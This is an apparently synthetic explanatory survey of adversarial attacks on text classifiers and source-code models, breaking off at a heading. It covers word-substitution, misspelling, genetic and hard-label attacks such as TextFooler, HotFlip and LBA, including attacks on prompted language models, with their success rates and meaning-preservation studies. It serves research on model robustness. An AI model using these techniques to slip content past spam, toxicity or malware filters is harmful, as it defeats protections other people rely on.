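# Adversarial attacks on text classifiers and source-code models

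## What counts as an adversarial example in text and in code

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer, while the correct answer stays the same. The term comes from research on photographs with faint, calculated noise added, but the same kind of error occurs with text and computer programs. Models now filter spam, sort news by topic, flag insecure code and predict who wrote a document. Small edits can change their output even when a reader would treat both versions of a text alike, or both versions of a program would produce the same result.

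An adversarial edit can be as small as one changed word or one renamed variable. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, give the review "Perfect performance by the actor", which a sentiment classifier rates positive with 99% confidence. With "Spotless" in place of "Perfect", the same classifier rates it negative with 100% confidence. Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, tested a model that predicts a function's name from its body. The model labelled a Java function that sorts a list of numbers `sort`, with a probability of 98.54%. When they renamed one variable from `array` to `ttypes`, the model labelled the function `contains`, with a probability of 99.97%.

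### How a classifier gets from an input to a label

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x and returns one label from a list. Software first splits the input into tokens, which are words, word fragments and punctuation marks in a text, or names, operators and brackets in a program. Each token has a number in the model's vocabulary, and the model uses that number to look up a vector, a row of values learned in training. Later layers combine these vectors into one score per label, usually rescaled so that the scores add up to 1, and the classifier returns the label with the highest score.

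"Perfect" and "Spotless" are therefore two separate rows in a table. They lead to similar scores only to the extent that training has given them similar vectors and made later layers respond to both in the same way. Some code models also take in the program's structure as a tree or a graph. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) describes how a large language model can do the same job without training for the task. The prompt contains the instruction and the text, the model generates its answer in words, and a further step maps those words to a label.

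### The definition for images

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They treated an image as a vector x of pixel values between 0 and 1, chose a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change d that made the network assign that label to x + d. They found such changes for every network they tried, and most of the changes were hard to see. Random noise did far less damage. On handwritten digits, about half the images still got the right label when noise made them barely readable, but none did after calculated changes roughly a sixteenth as strong.

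Later work mostly fixes a budget in advance. If y is the correct label, then x + d is an adversarial example when

f(x + d) ≠ y and ‖d‖ ≤ ε.

The norm ‖d‖ measures the size of the change, and ε (epsilon) is the largest size allowed. A common choice is the max norm, the largest change to any single pixel. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, justify the bound by the precision of the data. An image stored at 8 bits per pixel discards everything below 1/255 of the range, so a classifier's output should not depend on anything smaller.

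The same paper introduced the fast gradient sign method, which builds an adversarial image in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here θ is the model's weights and J is the loss, which training reduces and which is high when the correct label gets a low probability. The gradient ∇ₓ J gives, for each pixel, the rate at which the loss would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. The method uses only the sign of the gradient and changes every pixel's value by exactly ε in the direction that raises the loss. To force a chosen label t, the attacker instead takes one step of gradient descent on the loss for t, so the plus becomes a minus. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) presents both versions.

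Goodfellow and colleagues explain the effect with a linear model, whose score is the sum of each pixel times its weight. If there are n pixels and the weights have average magnitude a, changing each pixel by ε in its worst direction shifts the score by ε · a · n. The shift therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than ε.

Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, tested a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The network classified 98.63% of the clean test images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 60.20% under the one-step attack at ε = 0.15 and to 1.72% at ε = 0.30. Under projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps and returns to the permitted range after each, accuracy was 32.47% and 0.41% at the same two values of ε.

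### Discrete tokens, visible edits

The US standards institute, NIST (2025), traces attacks on text to 2004 work on linear spam filters, nine years before the paper by Szegedy and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example". *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) later adapted the image methods to networks that process sequences. The methods had to be adapted because neither the gradient step nor the norm bound works on tokens unchanged.

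A pixel can change slightly, from 0.500 to 0.507, but a token can only be replaced whole, as when "spotless" replaces "perfect". The gradient with respect to the token itself is zero, as Yefet and colleagues note, so it gives an attacker no direction to follow. The attacker can instead compute the gradient with respect to the token's vector, take a step, and find the nearest vector that belongs to a real token. That token may lie in a rather different direction from the step, and it may not be the best choice.

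The norm bound has a separate problem in text. For images, it stands in for the condition that nobody notices the change, but two different sequences of text are never entirely indistinguishable, as Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*. Counting the changes is a poor substitute because a small change can alter the meaning. Their example "Shall I compare thee to a winter's day?" differs from Shakespeare's line by one word and means something else. In a program, changing `<` to `<=` adds only one character but may introduce a bug. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) makes the same objection to distances between a model's internal vectors, because two texts can be close by that measure without being equivalent in meaning.

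Definitions for text and code therefore put a condition on meaning where the norm used to be. For text, Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, require

f(x′) ≠ y and Sim(x, x′) ≥ s,

where Sim is a similarity score between 0 and 1 and s a minimum, which they set at 0.84. They compute the score with a sentence encoder, a separate model that turns a whole sentence into one vector. For code, Yefet and colleagues start from a program that the model labels correctly and look for a semantically equivalent program that it labels wrongly. Their definition has no threshold: two programs are equivalent or they are not.

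Some researchers use the term more broadly. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) includes any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake, whether or not the attacker made it by altering an existing input. This broader definition makes sense for security because attackers don't always need to start from an existing input. A spammer who wants to get a particular message past a filter has to edit that message, but one who will settle for any advertisement can write a new one.

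### The four parts of an attack

The *TextAttack* paper presents a software library that rebuilds 16 published attacks from four interchangeable components: a goal, a set of permitted edits (called a "transformation"), constraints that an edited input must satisfy, and a search method that chooses which edits to try and in what order. The same components can describe attacks on code.

The review of the actor can serve as the text example. For code, suppose that a model which predicts function names labels this invented Python function `total`:

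```
def f(prices):
    s = sum(prices)
    return s
```

| Part | The review | The function |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Any label other than "positive" | The label `average` |
| Permitted edits | Replace a word with a near-synonym | Rename the local variable `s` |
| Constraints | Same part of speech; sentence similarity above a minimum | The new name is legal and clashes with no other name |
| Search method | Rank the words by their effect on the score, then try replacements word by word | Use the gradient to pick a promising name, test it, repeat |

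The constraint on the function is easy to break. If the attacker renames `s` to `sum`, the second line becomes `sum = sum(prices)`. Python then treats `sum` as a local variable without a value, and the program crashes. Renaming `prices` is also risky, because other code may pass that argument by name.

The search space, as *Searching for a Search Method* (2020) calls it, is the set of edited versions that the attacker can reach with the permitted edits and that pass the constraints. It grows quickly with the number of words that can be edited. The *TextAttack* versions of published attacks don't change very common words such as "by" and "the", so only three words in the review can be edited. With 50 choices for each, there are 125,000 versions before the constraints remove any. A greedy search, which makes its choice for one word before moving to the next, needs only about 150 trials, plus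 a few to rank the words, but it can miss edits that work only in combination.

Hummel and colleagues edited spam messages without searching for changes that would fool the filter. They trained a spam filter to 98.75% accuracy and applied a fixed series of edits to a few spam messages: writing "netw0rk cust0mer" for "network customer", adding extra spaces, and adding a polite closing phrase. The edits did not make the filter reclassify any message as legitimate. They take the contrast with their image results as a sign that vulnerability depends heavily on the kind of data. The comparison can't support that conclusion, because they used the gradient to choose the changes to the images but not the edits to the text.

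### What the attacker can see

The choice of search method depends on the attacker's access to the victim model, the model under attack. With white-box access, the attacker knows the model's weights and can compute gradients. NIST considers this a very strong assumption but explains that it is made to test a system against the worst case.

With score-based access, the attacker can submit inputs and read the output scores. In the review example, the attacker can delete one word at a time and see how far the 99% score falls. Hard-label access, which NIST calls decision-based, is more restrictive. The attacker sees only the label "positive" until an edit flips it, and can't tell whether earlier edits brought the label closer to flipping. Both are forms of black-box access, and in both every trial uses a query, which the model's operator may limit or charge for.

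An attacker who lacks full access to the target model can train a substitute model, use full access to the substitute to build adversarial examples, and try them on the target. Success on the target is called transfer. Szegedy and colleagues observed it between image networks that had no training images in common.

A targeted attack forces one chosen wrong output, as in the function example, while an untargeted attack accepts any wrong output, as in the review example. The two are equivalent for a classifier with only two labels. A model that names functions has thousands of labels, so forcing a particular wrong label is harder than causing any error.

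### Measuring success

Two figures recur in the literature. Attack success rate is the share of correctly classified inputs for which the attack finds a working adversarial example. After-attack accuracy is the share of all test inputs that the model still classifies correctly once the attack has run. If the attack leaves alone the inputs that the model already gets wrong, the two are linked:

success rate = (clean accuracy − after-attack accuracy) / clean accuracy

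Li and colleagues ran TextFooler, a word-substitution attack, against a BERT language model they had trained to sort news articles by topic. The attack reduced the model's accuracy from 94.5% to 19.1%. Dividing that drop by the original accuracy gives a success rate of 79.8%, close to the 79.6% in their table. A worse classifier can look more robust on this measure. If accuracy were 60% before the attack and still 19.1% after it, the success rate would be only 68%.

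Both figures are for a single attack, which could change at most 30% of an article's words and choose from at most 50 candidate replacements for each. Under the same limits, two other attacks reduced BERT's accuracy to 23.5% and 27.2%. After-attack accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the model's accuracy against the best possible attacker.

### Two meanings of "semantics-preserving"

Papers on text and papers on code both describe their edits as semantics-preserving, but they mean different things by the term. For text, it means that readers judge the meaning to be unchanged. Meaning can be preserved to different degrees, readers disagree about whether it has been, and a similarity score only approximates their judgement.

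An edit that preserves a text's meaning can still change its correct label. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* gives the example of a classifier that separates modern from early modern English. "Wherefore" means "why", but swapping one for the other changes the correct label. An edit can also change the meaning while leaving the label correct. An attack in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) turns the headline "Congress Passes Bill Allowing Space Tours" into one about the Senate, which keeps the topic but makes a different factual claim. Whether that edit is fair depends on whether one cares about the label or the content. Morris and colleagues therefore treat preserved meaning as one of four kinds of linguistic constraint that an attack may have to meet.

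In code, an adversarial edit leaves the program's behaviour unchanged, even if a reader would find the edit odd. Yefet and colleagues also fooled their model by adding an unused variable called `upperhexdigits` to the sorting function, which still sorts correctly. Many such edits are possible because the same behaviour can be written in many ways, a property that *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) identifies as what attacks on code models exploit.

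Researchers still need to check that code edits meet the stricter standard of preserving behaviour. Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025), in *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, found 94 supposedly behaviour-preserving edits across 28 publications. They implemented 39 of them using code shared by four of the publications, and inspected up to 20 edited functions for each. Of the 39 edits, 23 changed what the code did, though four publications are too few to estimate an error rate for the whole field. *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models* (2025) describes one remedy, verifying that each altered program still works before using it in a test.

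### Who makes such edits

Spammers have the oldest motive for fooling a classifier. Malware writers have a similar one, because their programs must get past a detector and still do damage. Yefet and colleagues add a developer who slips a deliberate bug past an automated checker, and another who words code so that a search engine ranks it too high.

Other people want to mislead software that identifies authors. A whistleblower may rewrite a document, or a programmer may rewrite a code contribution, to avoid being identified. Someone with worse intentions may imitate another person's style so that the software names that person. Researchers make the same edits to test how far a model's accuracy on ordinary inputs can be trusted, and they have produced nearly all published measurements.

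There is less evidence from real attackers, and it suggests they use cruder methods. NIST cites a study of a commercial phishing detector that examines images of web pages. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred the images, using methods that didn't require a gradient.

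## Replacing words to mislead a text classifier: TextFooler

TextFooler is an attack that replaces words in a text with near-synonyms until a classifier changes its label. It uses the victim model's output scores to rank the words by their influence on the classifier, then replaces them in that order. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin et al., 2019) presented TextFooler as a simple baseline for later attacks to beat. *LBA* (Guo, Zhong et al., 2026) still uses it as a baseline, basing its own attack's query limits on the number of queries TextFooler needs.

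### Ranking the words by deletion

To rank the words, the attack deletes each one in turn and queries the model with the rest of the text. Let X be the text, Y its correct label, F_Y(X) the model's score for that label, and X∖w the text without the word w. If the model still chooses Y after the deletion, the importance of w is the fall in the score for Y:

I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w)

If the deletion makes the model choose another label Z, the formula adds the rise in the score for Z:

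I(w) = [F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w)] + [F_Z(X∖w) − F_Z(X)]

The extra term moves words that can flip the label on their own towards the top of the list.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a sentiment classifier scores "a dull, predictable film" 0.90 negative and 0.10 positive. Without "dull", the negative score is 0.55 and the label stays negative, so the importance of "dull" is 0.90 − 0.55 = 0.35. Without "predictable", the scores are 0.40 negative and 0.60 positive. The label flips, so the importance of "predictable" also includes the rise in the positive score, which gives (0.90 − 0.40) + (0.60 − 0.10) = 1.00. If deleting "film" leaves a negative score of 0.88, its importance is 0.02. TextFooler leaves stop words, which are very common words such as "a", out of the ranking because replacing them tends to break the grammar. The ranking is therefore "predictable", "dull", "film".

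### From a ranked word to a replacement

The attack then works down the list. For each word, it goes through four steps:

1. It looks up the 50 nearest words in a table of word vectors and keeps those with a cosine similarity above 0.7. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and it equals 1 when they point in the same direction.
2. It discards candidates that are a different part of speech from the original word.
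3. It puts each remaining candidate into the text and uses a sentence encoder to score how similar the new text is to the old one. Candidates below a preset minimum drop out.
4. It queries the victim model with each surviving version. If any of them flip the label, the attack picks the one with the highest sentence similarity and stops. Otherwise it keeps the replacement that lowers the score for the correct label most, and moves to the next word.

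In the invented example, suppose the table lists "foreseeable", "unsurprising" and "predictably" as replacements for "predictable". The part-of-speech filter removes the adverb "predictably". The negative score is 0.62 with "foreseeable" and 0.71 with "unsurprising". Neither flips the label, so the attack keeps "foreseeable", which gives the lower score. For "dull", three candidates pass the filters: "boring" gives a negative score of 0.66, "drab" 0.47 and "muted" 0.44. Both "drab" and "muted" flip the label. If the encoder scores the version with "drab" as closer to the original, the attack picks it, even though "muted" lowers the negative score further. The result is "a drab, foreseeable film", which the classifier labels positive with a score of 0.53. The attack has used ten queries: one for the original, four for the deletions and five for the replacements.

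The paper describes step 3 in two ways. In the prose, the encoder compares each new version of the text with the original, but in the pseudocode it compares each one with the previous version. Under the pseudocode rule, small losses of meaning can add up, because each version only has to resemble the one before it.

### Results on the classifiers of 2019

Jin and colleagues attacked three kinds of classifier, using 1,000 test texts from each dataset. Two were older designs: a convolutional network, which scans short runs of words, and an LSTM, which reads a text word by word. The third was BERT, with 110 million parameters. The results for BERT were:

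| Dataset | Average length in words | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Success rate | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR (short movie reviews) | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 86.6% | 16.7% | 166 |
| AG's News (news topics) | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 86.7% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 93.2% | 13.9% | 827 |
| IMDB (long movie reviews) | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 85.0% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
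| Fake-news detection | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 80.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |

For MR, the success rate is (86.0 − 11.5) / 86.0 = 86.6%. The attack changed about three words in an average MR review and 13 in an average IMDB review, and it used between five and eight queries per word of text. Accuracy after the attack was highest on fake news because making a real article look fake to the classifier was easy, but making a fake one look real was much harder.

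The older networks were even less robust. On IMDB, the LSTM's accuracy fell from 89.8% to 0.3% with 5.1% of the words changed, and the convolutional network's accuracy fell from 89.2% to 0.0% with 3.5% changed. TextFooler also worked on textual entailment, where a model decides whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. On SNLI, a dataset of such pairs, BERT's accuracy fell from 89.4% to 4.0% after an average of 60 queries. These figures are dated and don't indicate how accurate current systems are.

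Most of the drop in accuracy comes from the word ranking. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words in MR reviews but chose them at random, BERT still classified 68.3% of the reviews correctly. Removing the sentence-similarity filter had a smaller effect. It lowered accuracy from 11.5% to 6.2% and the average similarity score from 0.65 to 0.58. The results also depend on the limits placed on the attack. Under the limits Li, Xu and colleagues set, BERT's accuracy on news articles fell only to 19.1%, compared with 12.5% in Jin and colleagues' tests.

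Many of the examples worked only on the model they were built against. On IMDB reviews altered to fool BERT, the LSTM was still 85.1% accurate and the convolutional network 84.1%. More examples transferred on SNLI, where the two other models tested correctly classified 54.6% and 58.2% of the examples built against BERT. Adversarial training raised BERT's after-attack accuracy on MR only from 11.5% to 18.7%.

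For the human evaluation, Jin and colleagues sampled 100 MR reviews altered to fool the LSTM and 100 SNLI pairs altered to fool BERT. Two native English speakers carried out each task. The labels they gave to the original and altered texts agreed in 92% of cases on MR and 85% on SNLI. They rated the grammar of the altered reviews 4.01 out of 5, against 4.22 for the originals. They also marked each altered text as similar (1), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0) to its original, and the MR average was 0.91. No one judged the reviews that fooled BERT, so the human evaluation does not check the 86.6% success rate.

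The paper also lists typical failures. "One man shows the ransom money to the other" became "One man testify the ransom money to the other", because "testify" is a synonym for another sense of "show". Changing "a kid is running" to "a girl is running" keeps the grammar, but the new sentence no longer follows from a premise about a kid. Later evaluations found that many TextFooler examples change the meaning (see the next section).

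### Other sources of replacement words

Several other attacks use the same general method as TextFooler but get their candidate replacements from other sources. Word vectors are a risky source because words with opposite meanings often appear in similar contexts. In *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Text Attacks*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2021) point out that the nearest neighbours of "expensive" in GloVe, a common set of vectors, include "cheaper" as well as "pricey" and "costly". TextFooler uses vectors that other researchers had adjusted to bring synonyms together.

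PWWS, short for probability weighted word saliency, takes its synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database of English. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019) also let it replace the names of people, places and organisations. The new name is the most frequent one of the same type that never appears in texts with the correct label. This exploits the links the classifier has learned between names and topics, but it can also turn a true news report into a false one. The version in the TextAttack library imports only two constraints, which stop the attack from changing a word twice or changing stop words. Neither requires the whole text to stay similar to the original.

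Replacing words one at a time can break fixed phrases. Yang and colleagues give the example of "New York" turning into "Fresh York". Their attack first checks whether two neighbouring words have a synonym as a pair. In one business story, replacing "New York" with "Empire State" was enough to make an LSTM label the story as science and technology.

*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses a language model, BERT, to propose the replacements. BERT learned during training to fill in hidden words, so in a single pass it can list the most likely words for every position in a text. The attack leaves the original words visible during this pass, which keeps the suggestions closer to the original meaning. If it hid "cat" in "I like the cat", "dog" would fit just as well.

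A replacement word can fit a sentence and still change the sentence's meaning. Yang and colleagues note that "the food was good" and "the food was bad" are equally fluent. BERT-Attack therefore filters out antonyms in sentiment tasks, though Li and colleagues concede that some antonyms and irrelevant words get through.

On IMDB, BERT-Attack reduced a BERT classifier's accuracy to 11.4% by changing 4.4% of the words, using 454 queries. It lowered accuracy slightly more than TextFooler did, with fewer than half the queries. Human judges labelled 85% of the altered reviews correctly, compared with 91% of the originals. On MultiNLI, another entailment dataset, their accuracy fell from 90% to 70%. In one example, the attack changed the premise "Some rooms have balconies" to "Many rooms have balconies". When human accuracy falls that far, the attack's success rate also includes pairs that readers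 find difficult or whose correct answer has changed.

### Choosing the order and searching more widely

TextFooler ranks a word by what happens when it disappears, without checking whether the word has an effective replacement. PWWS takes both into account. For each word w, it finds the synonym that lowers the score for the correct label most, and calls this fall ΔP(w). It also measures the word's saliency S(w), which is the fall in the score when a marker for an unknown word takes its place. The priority of the word is

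H(w) = softmax(S)(w) · ΔP(w),

where softmax turns the saliency values into positive weights that add up to 1. Ren and colleagues compared this order with one based on saliency alone, using the same synonyms. Against a convolutional network on IMDB, the saliency order left an accuracy of 9.64% and changed 14.38% of the words. PWWS left 5.50% and changed only 3.81%. It was less effective where there were more labels. On questions from Yahoo! Answers, sorted into ten topics, an LSTM still got 53.00% right after PWWS had changed 35.10% of the words.

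Yang and colleagues point out that a greedy search that replaces words in any fixed order may never find that replacing the first- and third-ranked words fools a model when replacing the first and second does not. A genetic algorithm reduces this risk by developing many altered versions of the text at once. The algorithm in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) starts with 60 versions, each with one word replaced. To choose a replacement, it takes up to eight words close to the original in embedding space, keeps the four that a language model scores as most natural in context, and picks the one that most raises the classifier's score for the attacker's chosen wrong label.

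That score is also the version's fitness, and fitter versions are more likely to become parents of the next generation. Each child text takes the word at each position from one of its two parents at random, and the algorithm then replaces one more word in the child. The search ends when the classifier gives a version the chosen label or after 20 generations.

On IMDB reviews cut to 100 words, this attack fooled an LSTM 97% of the time and changed 14.7% of the words on average. A greedy search with the same replacement step succeeded 52% of the time. The attack's success rate was lower on SNLI, at 70%, partly because a 25% limit on changes allows only two replacements in a nine-word sentence. Twenty volunteers labeled the altered IMDB reviews, and 92.3% of their answers matched the original label. They rated the similarity of original and altered reviews at 2.23 on a scale from 1 (very similar)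 to 4 (very different). That is close to the middle of the scale, although Alzantot and colleagues describe the difference as small.

Jin and colleagues report that TextFooler beat the genetic attack on IMDB, with a success rate of 99.7% against 97.0%. The genetic attack's figures match those in its original paper, which used shorter reviews and a 20% limit on changes, so the two rates are not directly comparable. The difference in speed is clearer. In tests against BERT by Li and colleagues, the genetic attack took 2,582 seconds per IMDB review, compared with 42.4 for TextFooler and 16.0 for BERT-Attack. The genetic attack needed 6,493 queries per review and left BERT with an accuracy of 45.7%, though Li and colleagues ran it on only 50 reviews.

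Researchers still use genetic search. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* introduces GAversary, which chooses words at random so that the search doesn't settle too early on one set of changes. The paper reports that GAversary lowers accuracy more than other recent attacks do.

### Changing letters instead of words

Misspelling attacks rely on readers to recognise a word with a wrong letter in it. With white-box access, an attacker can use gradients to find the most damaging letter. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, represent each character as a one-hot vector, a row of zeros with a single 1 in that character's place in the alphabet. Changing the letter a to b moves the 1 from one place to the other. The estimated change in the loss J is

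∂J/∂x(b) − ∂J/∂x(a),

where x(a) and x(b) are the entries for the two letters at that position in the text. The formula treats these entries as if they could vary continuously, so its result is only an estimate. It is very cheap, however, because one gradient computation covers every letter at every position. A text of 200 characters with an alphabet of 70 has 200 × 69 = 13,800 possible changes, and an attacker without gradients would have to test them one at a time. To find changes that work well together, HotFlip keeps the ten most promising texts at each step and extends each of them.

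Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip on a news classifier that reads individual characters, allowing it to change up to 10% of them. It fooled the classifier on more than 90% of the texts, even when they counted only wrong answers given with at least 90% confidence. When they lowered that threshold to 50%, the attack changed 4.18% of the characters on average. In a story about Soweto, changing "mood" to "mooP" switched the classifier's label from world news, with 57% confidence, to science and technology, with 95% confidence. Such errors barely affected people, whose median accuracy was 87.49% on the original texts and 85.71% on the altered ones. A character-level model is vulnerable because one wrong letter can give a word a quite different vector. In this classifier, the vector for "loral", a misspelling of "local", was closest to the one for "moral".

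Ebrahimi and colleagues also tried HotFlip on whole words, with stricter limits than TextFooler's. A replacement needed a cosine similarity above 0.8 to the original word and the same part of speech, and the attack could change only one or two words per sentence. It found 41 adversarial examples, 2% of the sentences that the model had classified correctly. The victim model and word vectors differ from those in the TextFooler tests, but the result suggests that TextFooler's high success rates depend partly on its loose limits.

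Black-box attackers can make similar edits. According to Yang and colleagues, DeepWordBug deletes words one by one to find the important ones, then changes letters in those words. TextBugger combines misspellings with word replacements and fooled an LSTM on 86.7% of IMDB reviews, according to Jin and colleagues. Ebrahimi and colleagues cite a 2017 study of Perspective, Google's tool for scoring comments for toxicity, in which adding spaces or dots between letters drastically changed the scores.

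Running a spell checker before the classifier can undo many misspellings. HotFlip is especially vulnerable to this defence because it accepts a change only if the result is not a word in the vocabulary. Adversarial training gave weaker protection, lowering HotFlip's success rate from 98.16% to 69.32%.

The main designs differ in these parts of the recipe:

| Attack | Access | Source of candidates | Search method |
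|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | White-box | Any letter | Gradient estimates, ten texts kept at each step |
| Genetic attack | Score-based | Word vectors and a language model | 60 versions over up to 20 generations |
| PWWS | Score-based | WordNet and a list of names | Greedy, ordered by saliency and best replacement |
| TextFooler | Score-based | Word vectors adjusted for synonyms | Greedy, ordered by deletion |
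| BERT-Attack | Score-based | BERT's predictions | Greedy, ordered by masking each word |

### Hard-label attacks with few queries

Guo and colleagues point out that most commercial services return a label without scores. Ranking words by the effect of deleting them is then of little use, because removing one word usually leaves the label unchanged. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) instead starts from a heavily altered text. The attack picks 30% of the positions at random and inserts random synonyms until the label flips. It then restores original words one at a time, in an order based on sentence similarity, as long as the label stays wrong. A genetic algorithm improves the remaining replacements.

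Later hard-label attacks kept this starting point but changed the search. TextHoaxer (2022) and LeapAttack (2023) estimate gradients in the space of word vectors, while HQA-Attack (2024) estimates a promising direction for each word. Guo and colleagues object that all of these searches are greedy. Their attack, LBA (July 2026), can return to positions it has already changed.

LBA starts from the same kind of altered text and considers only the positions where a word has changed. At each step it picks one of these positions at random and proposes a random synonym. It then rates the new version by multiplying two values. The first reflects how often changes at that position have flipped the label so far. The second is a quality score, with a weight of 0.50 for the reduction in changed words, 0.25 for sentence similarity and 0.25 for grammar and fluency. The higher the product, the more likely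 LBA is to accept the version, and it uses a query only on versions it accepts. The random element comes from Metropolis–Hastings sampling, a method for drawing samples from a distribution that is hard to compute directly. It lets LBA occasionally accept a weaker version to avoid getting stuck.

Guo and colleagues tested the attack on 500 texts from each of four datasets. Their six victim models were a convolutional network, an LSTM, BERT, LLaMA2-7b-chat, Vicuna-7b and a GPT-4o-mini model from March 2025. Each dataset had three query budgets, and every query counted, including those for the starting text. For BERT on the smallest budget, the results were:

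| Dataset | Three query budgets | Success rate, hard-label attacks | Words changed, LBA | Words changed, next best | Success rate, TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 50, 100, 150 | 90.7% | 14.0% | 21.6% | 13.7% |
| AG's News | 100, 200, 300 | 78.0% | 14.3% | 25.4% | 16.1% |
| Yelp | 200, 400, 600 | 97.1% | 8.2% | 17.2% | 32.2% |
| IMDB | 400, 700, 1,000 | 87.3% | 4.2% | 14.1% | 40.3% |

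All the hard-label attacks have the same success rate because they share a starting method, which determines whether the label flips. LBA stays closer to the original text than the others, but on MR this advantage shrinks as the query budget grows. With 150 queries, LBA changed 12.1% of the words and HQA-Attack changed 14.4%, and their similarity scores were almost equal.

TextFooler did far worse on these query budgets, even though it had access to the scores. It uses one query per word to rank the words before it tries any replacement, so it often ran out of queries. It also rejects replacements that fall below its similarity minimum, whereas a hard-label attack succeeds as soon as the label changes, however poor the text. When TextFooler did succeed on IMDB with the smallest budget, it changed only 3.1% of the words, fewer than LBA did.

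The attack also worked on language models prompted to classify text. With the smallest budget, its success rate on MR was 96.6% against Vicuna, 89.6% against LLaMA2 and 71.7% against GPT-4o-mini. The rates on Yelp were lower, at 74.7%, 63.1% and 50.7%. LLaMA2 and Vicuna date from 2023, so these figures don't describe the strongest models of 2026.

Guo and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the examples that fooled BERT kept their correct label. On IMDB, GPT-4o correctly labelled 91.9% of LBA's examples, close to its 93.3% accuracy on the original reviews. On MR, its accuracy was 91.5% on the originals but only 66.2% on the altered reviews. Counting only the examples that GPT-4o labelled correctly would reduce LBA's success rate on MR from 90.7% to about 60%. This correction is rough because some valid examples may also mislead GPT-4o. Ten volunteers also labelled 50 of LBA's examples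 from each dataset and were right 90.6% of the time on IMDB and 70.4% on MR. Successful examples can also read very oddly, such as a restaurant review in which LBA replaced "notch" in "top notch" with "buttocks".

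## Do the reworded texts keep their meaning?

An attack's success rate measures how often it changes the label, regardless of whether readers think the altered text keeps its original meaning. Jin and colleagues asked two judges whether reviews altered by TextFooler were similar to the originals, and the average score was 0.91 out of 1. Morris and colleagues asked more judges a more precise question about TextFooler and the genetic attack, and the results were much less favourable.

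### Four kinds of constraint

They sort the constraints that an altered text may have to satisfy into four kinds. Semantic constraints require the meaning to stay the same. Grammaticality constraints rule out new grammatical errors. Overlap constraints limit how much the characters may differ, for example by capping the edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other. Non-suspicion constraints require the text to look unaltered. In the table below, the overlap example is an invented variation on Shakespeare, and TextFooler produced the other three when it attacked BERT on movie reviews.

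| Constraint | Original | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| Semantics | a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride | a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike |
| Grammaticality | A grating, emaciated flick. | A grates, lanky flick. |
| Overlap | Shall I compare thee to a summer's day? | Shall i conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day? |
| Non-suspicion | Great character interaction. | Gargantuan character interaction. |

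Attacks that swap synonyms, and those that insert or remove words, aim to meet all four criteria. Others aim to meet only some of them. A misspelling attack keeps the edit distance small but ignores grammar, while an attack that paraphrases whole sentences may keep the grammar but change most of the characters.

### What readers made of the altered texts

For each combination of attack and dataset, Morris and colleagues drew 100 successful examples and collected ten crowdworker ratings per example. The workers saw the original and reworded texts side by side, with the differences highlighted, and rated the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Morris and colleagues proposed a minimum average of 4 ("agree"). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70.

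Morris and colleagues argue that the wording of the question matters, because people tend to call two passages similar when they share most of their words, even if the meanings differ. The two studies also used different texts. Jin and colleagues' judges read reviews altered to fool an LSTM, while the crowdworkers read reviews altered to fool BERT, which took slightly more changes. The crowdworkers also did not agree closely with one another. On average, only about five of the ten chose the most common answer for a text.

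LanguageTool, an open-source grammar checker, found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of the genetic attack's. Some were errors that people rarely make, such as putting "a" before a plural noun, which rose from 20 cases to 294 across 3,115 examples.

In a separate test, judges read a mix of real movie reviews and reviews altered by TextFooler, and guessed which were which. They were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. They marked 57% of the altered reviews and 18.6% of the real ones as computer-altered, so 43% of the altered reviews passed as genuine.

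### TFAdjusted, a stricter TextFooler

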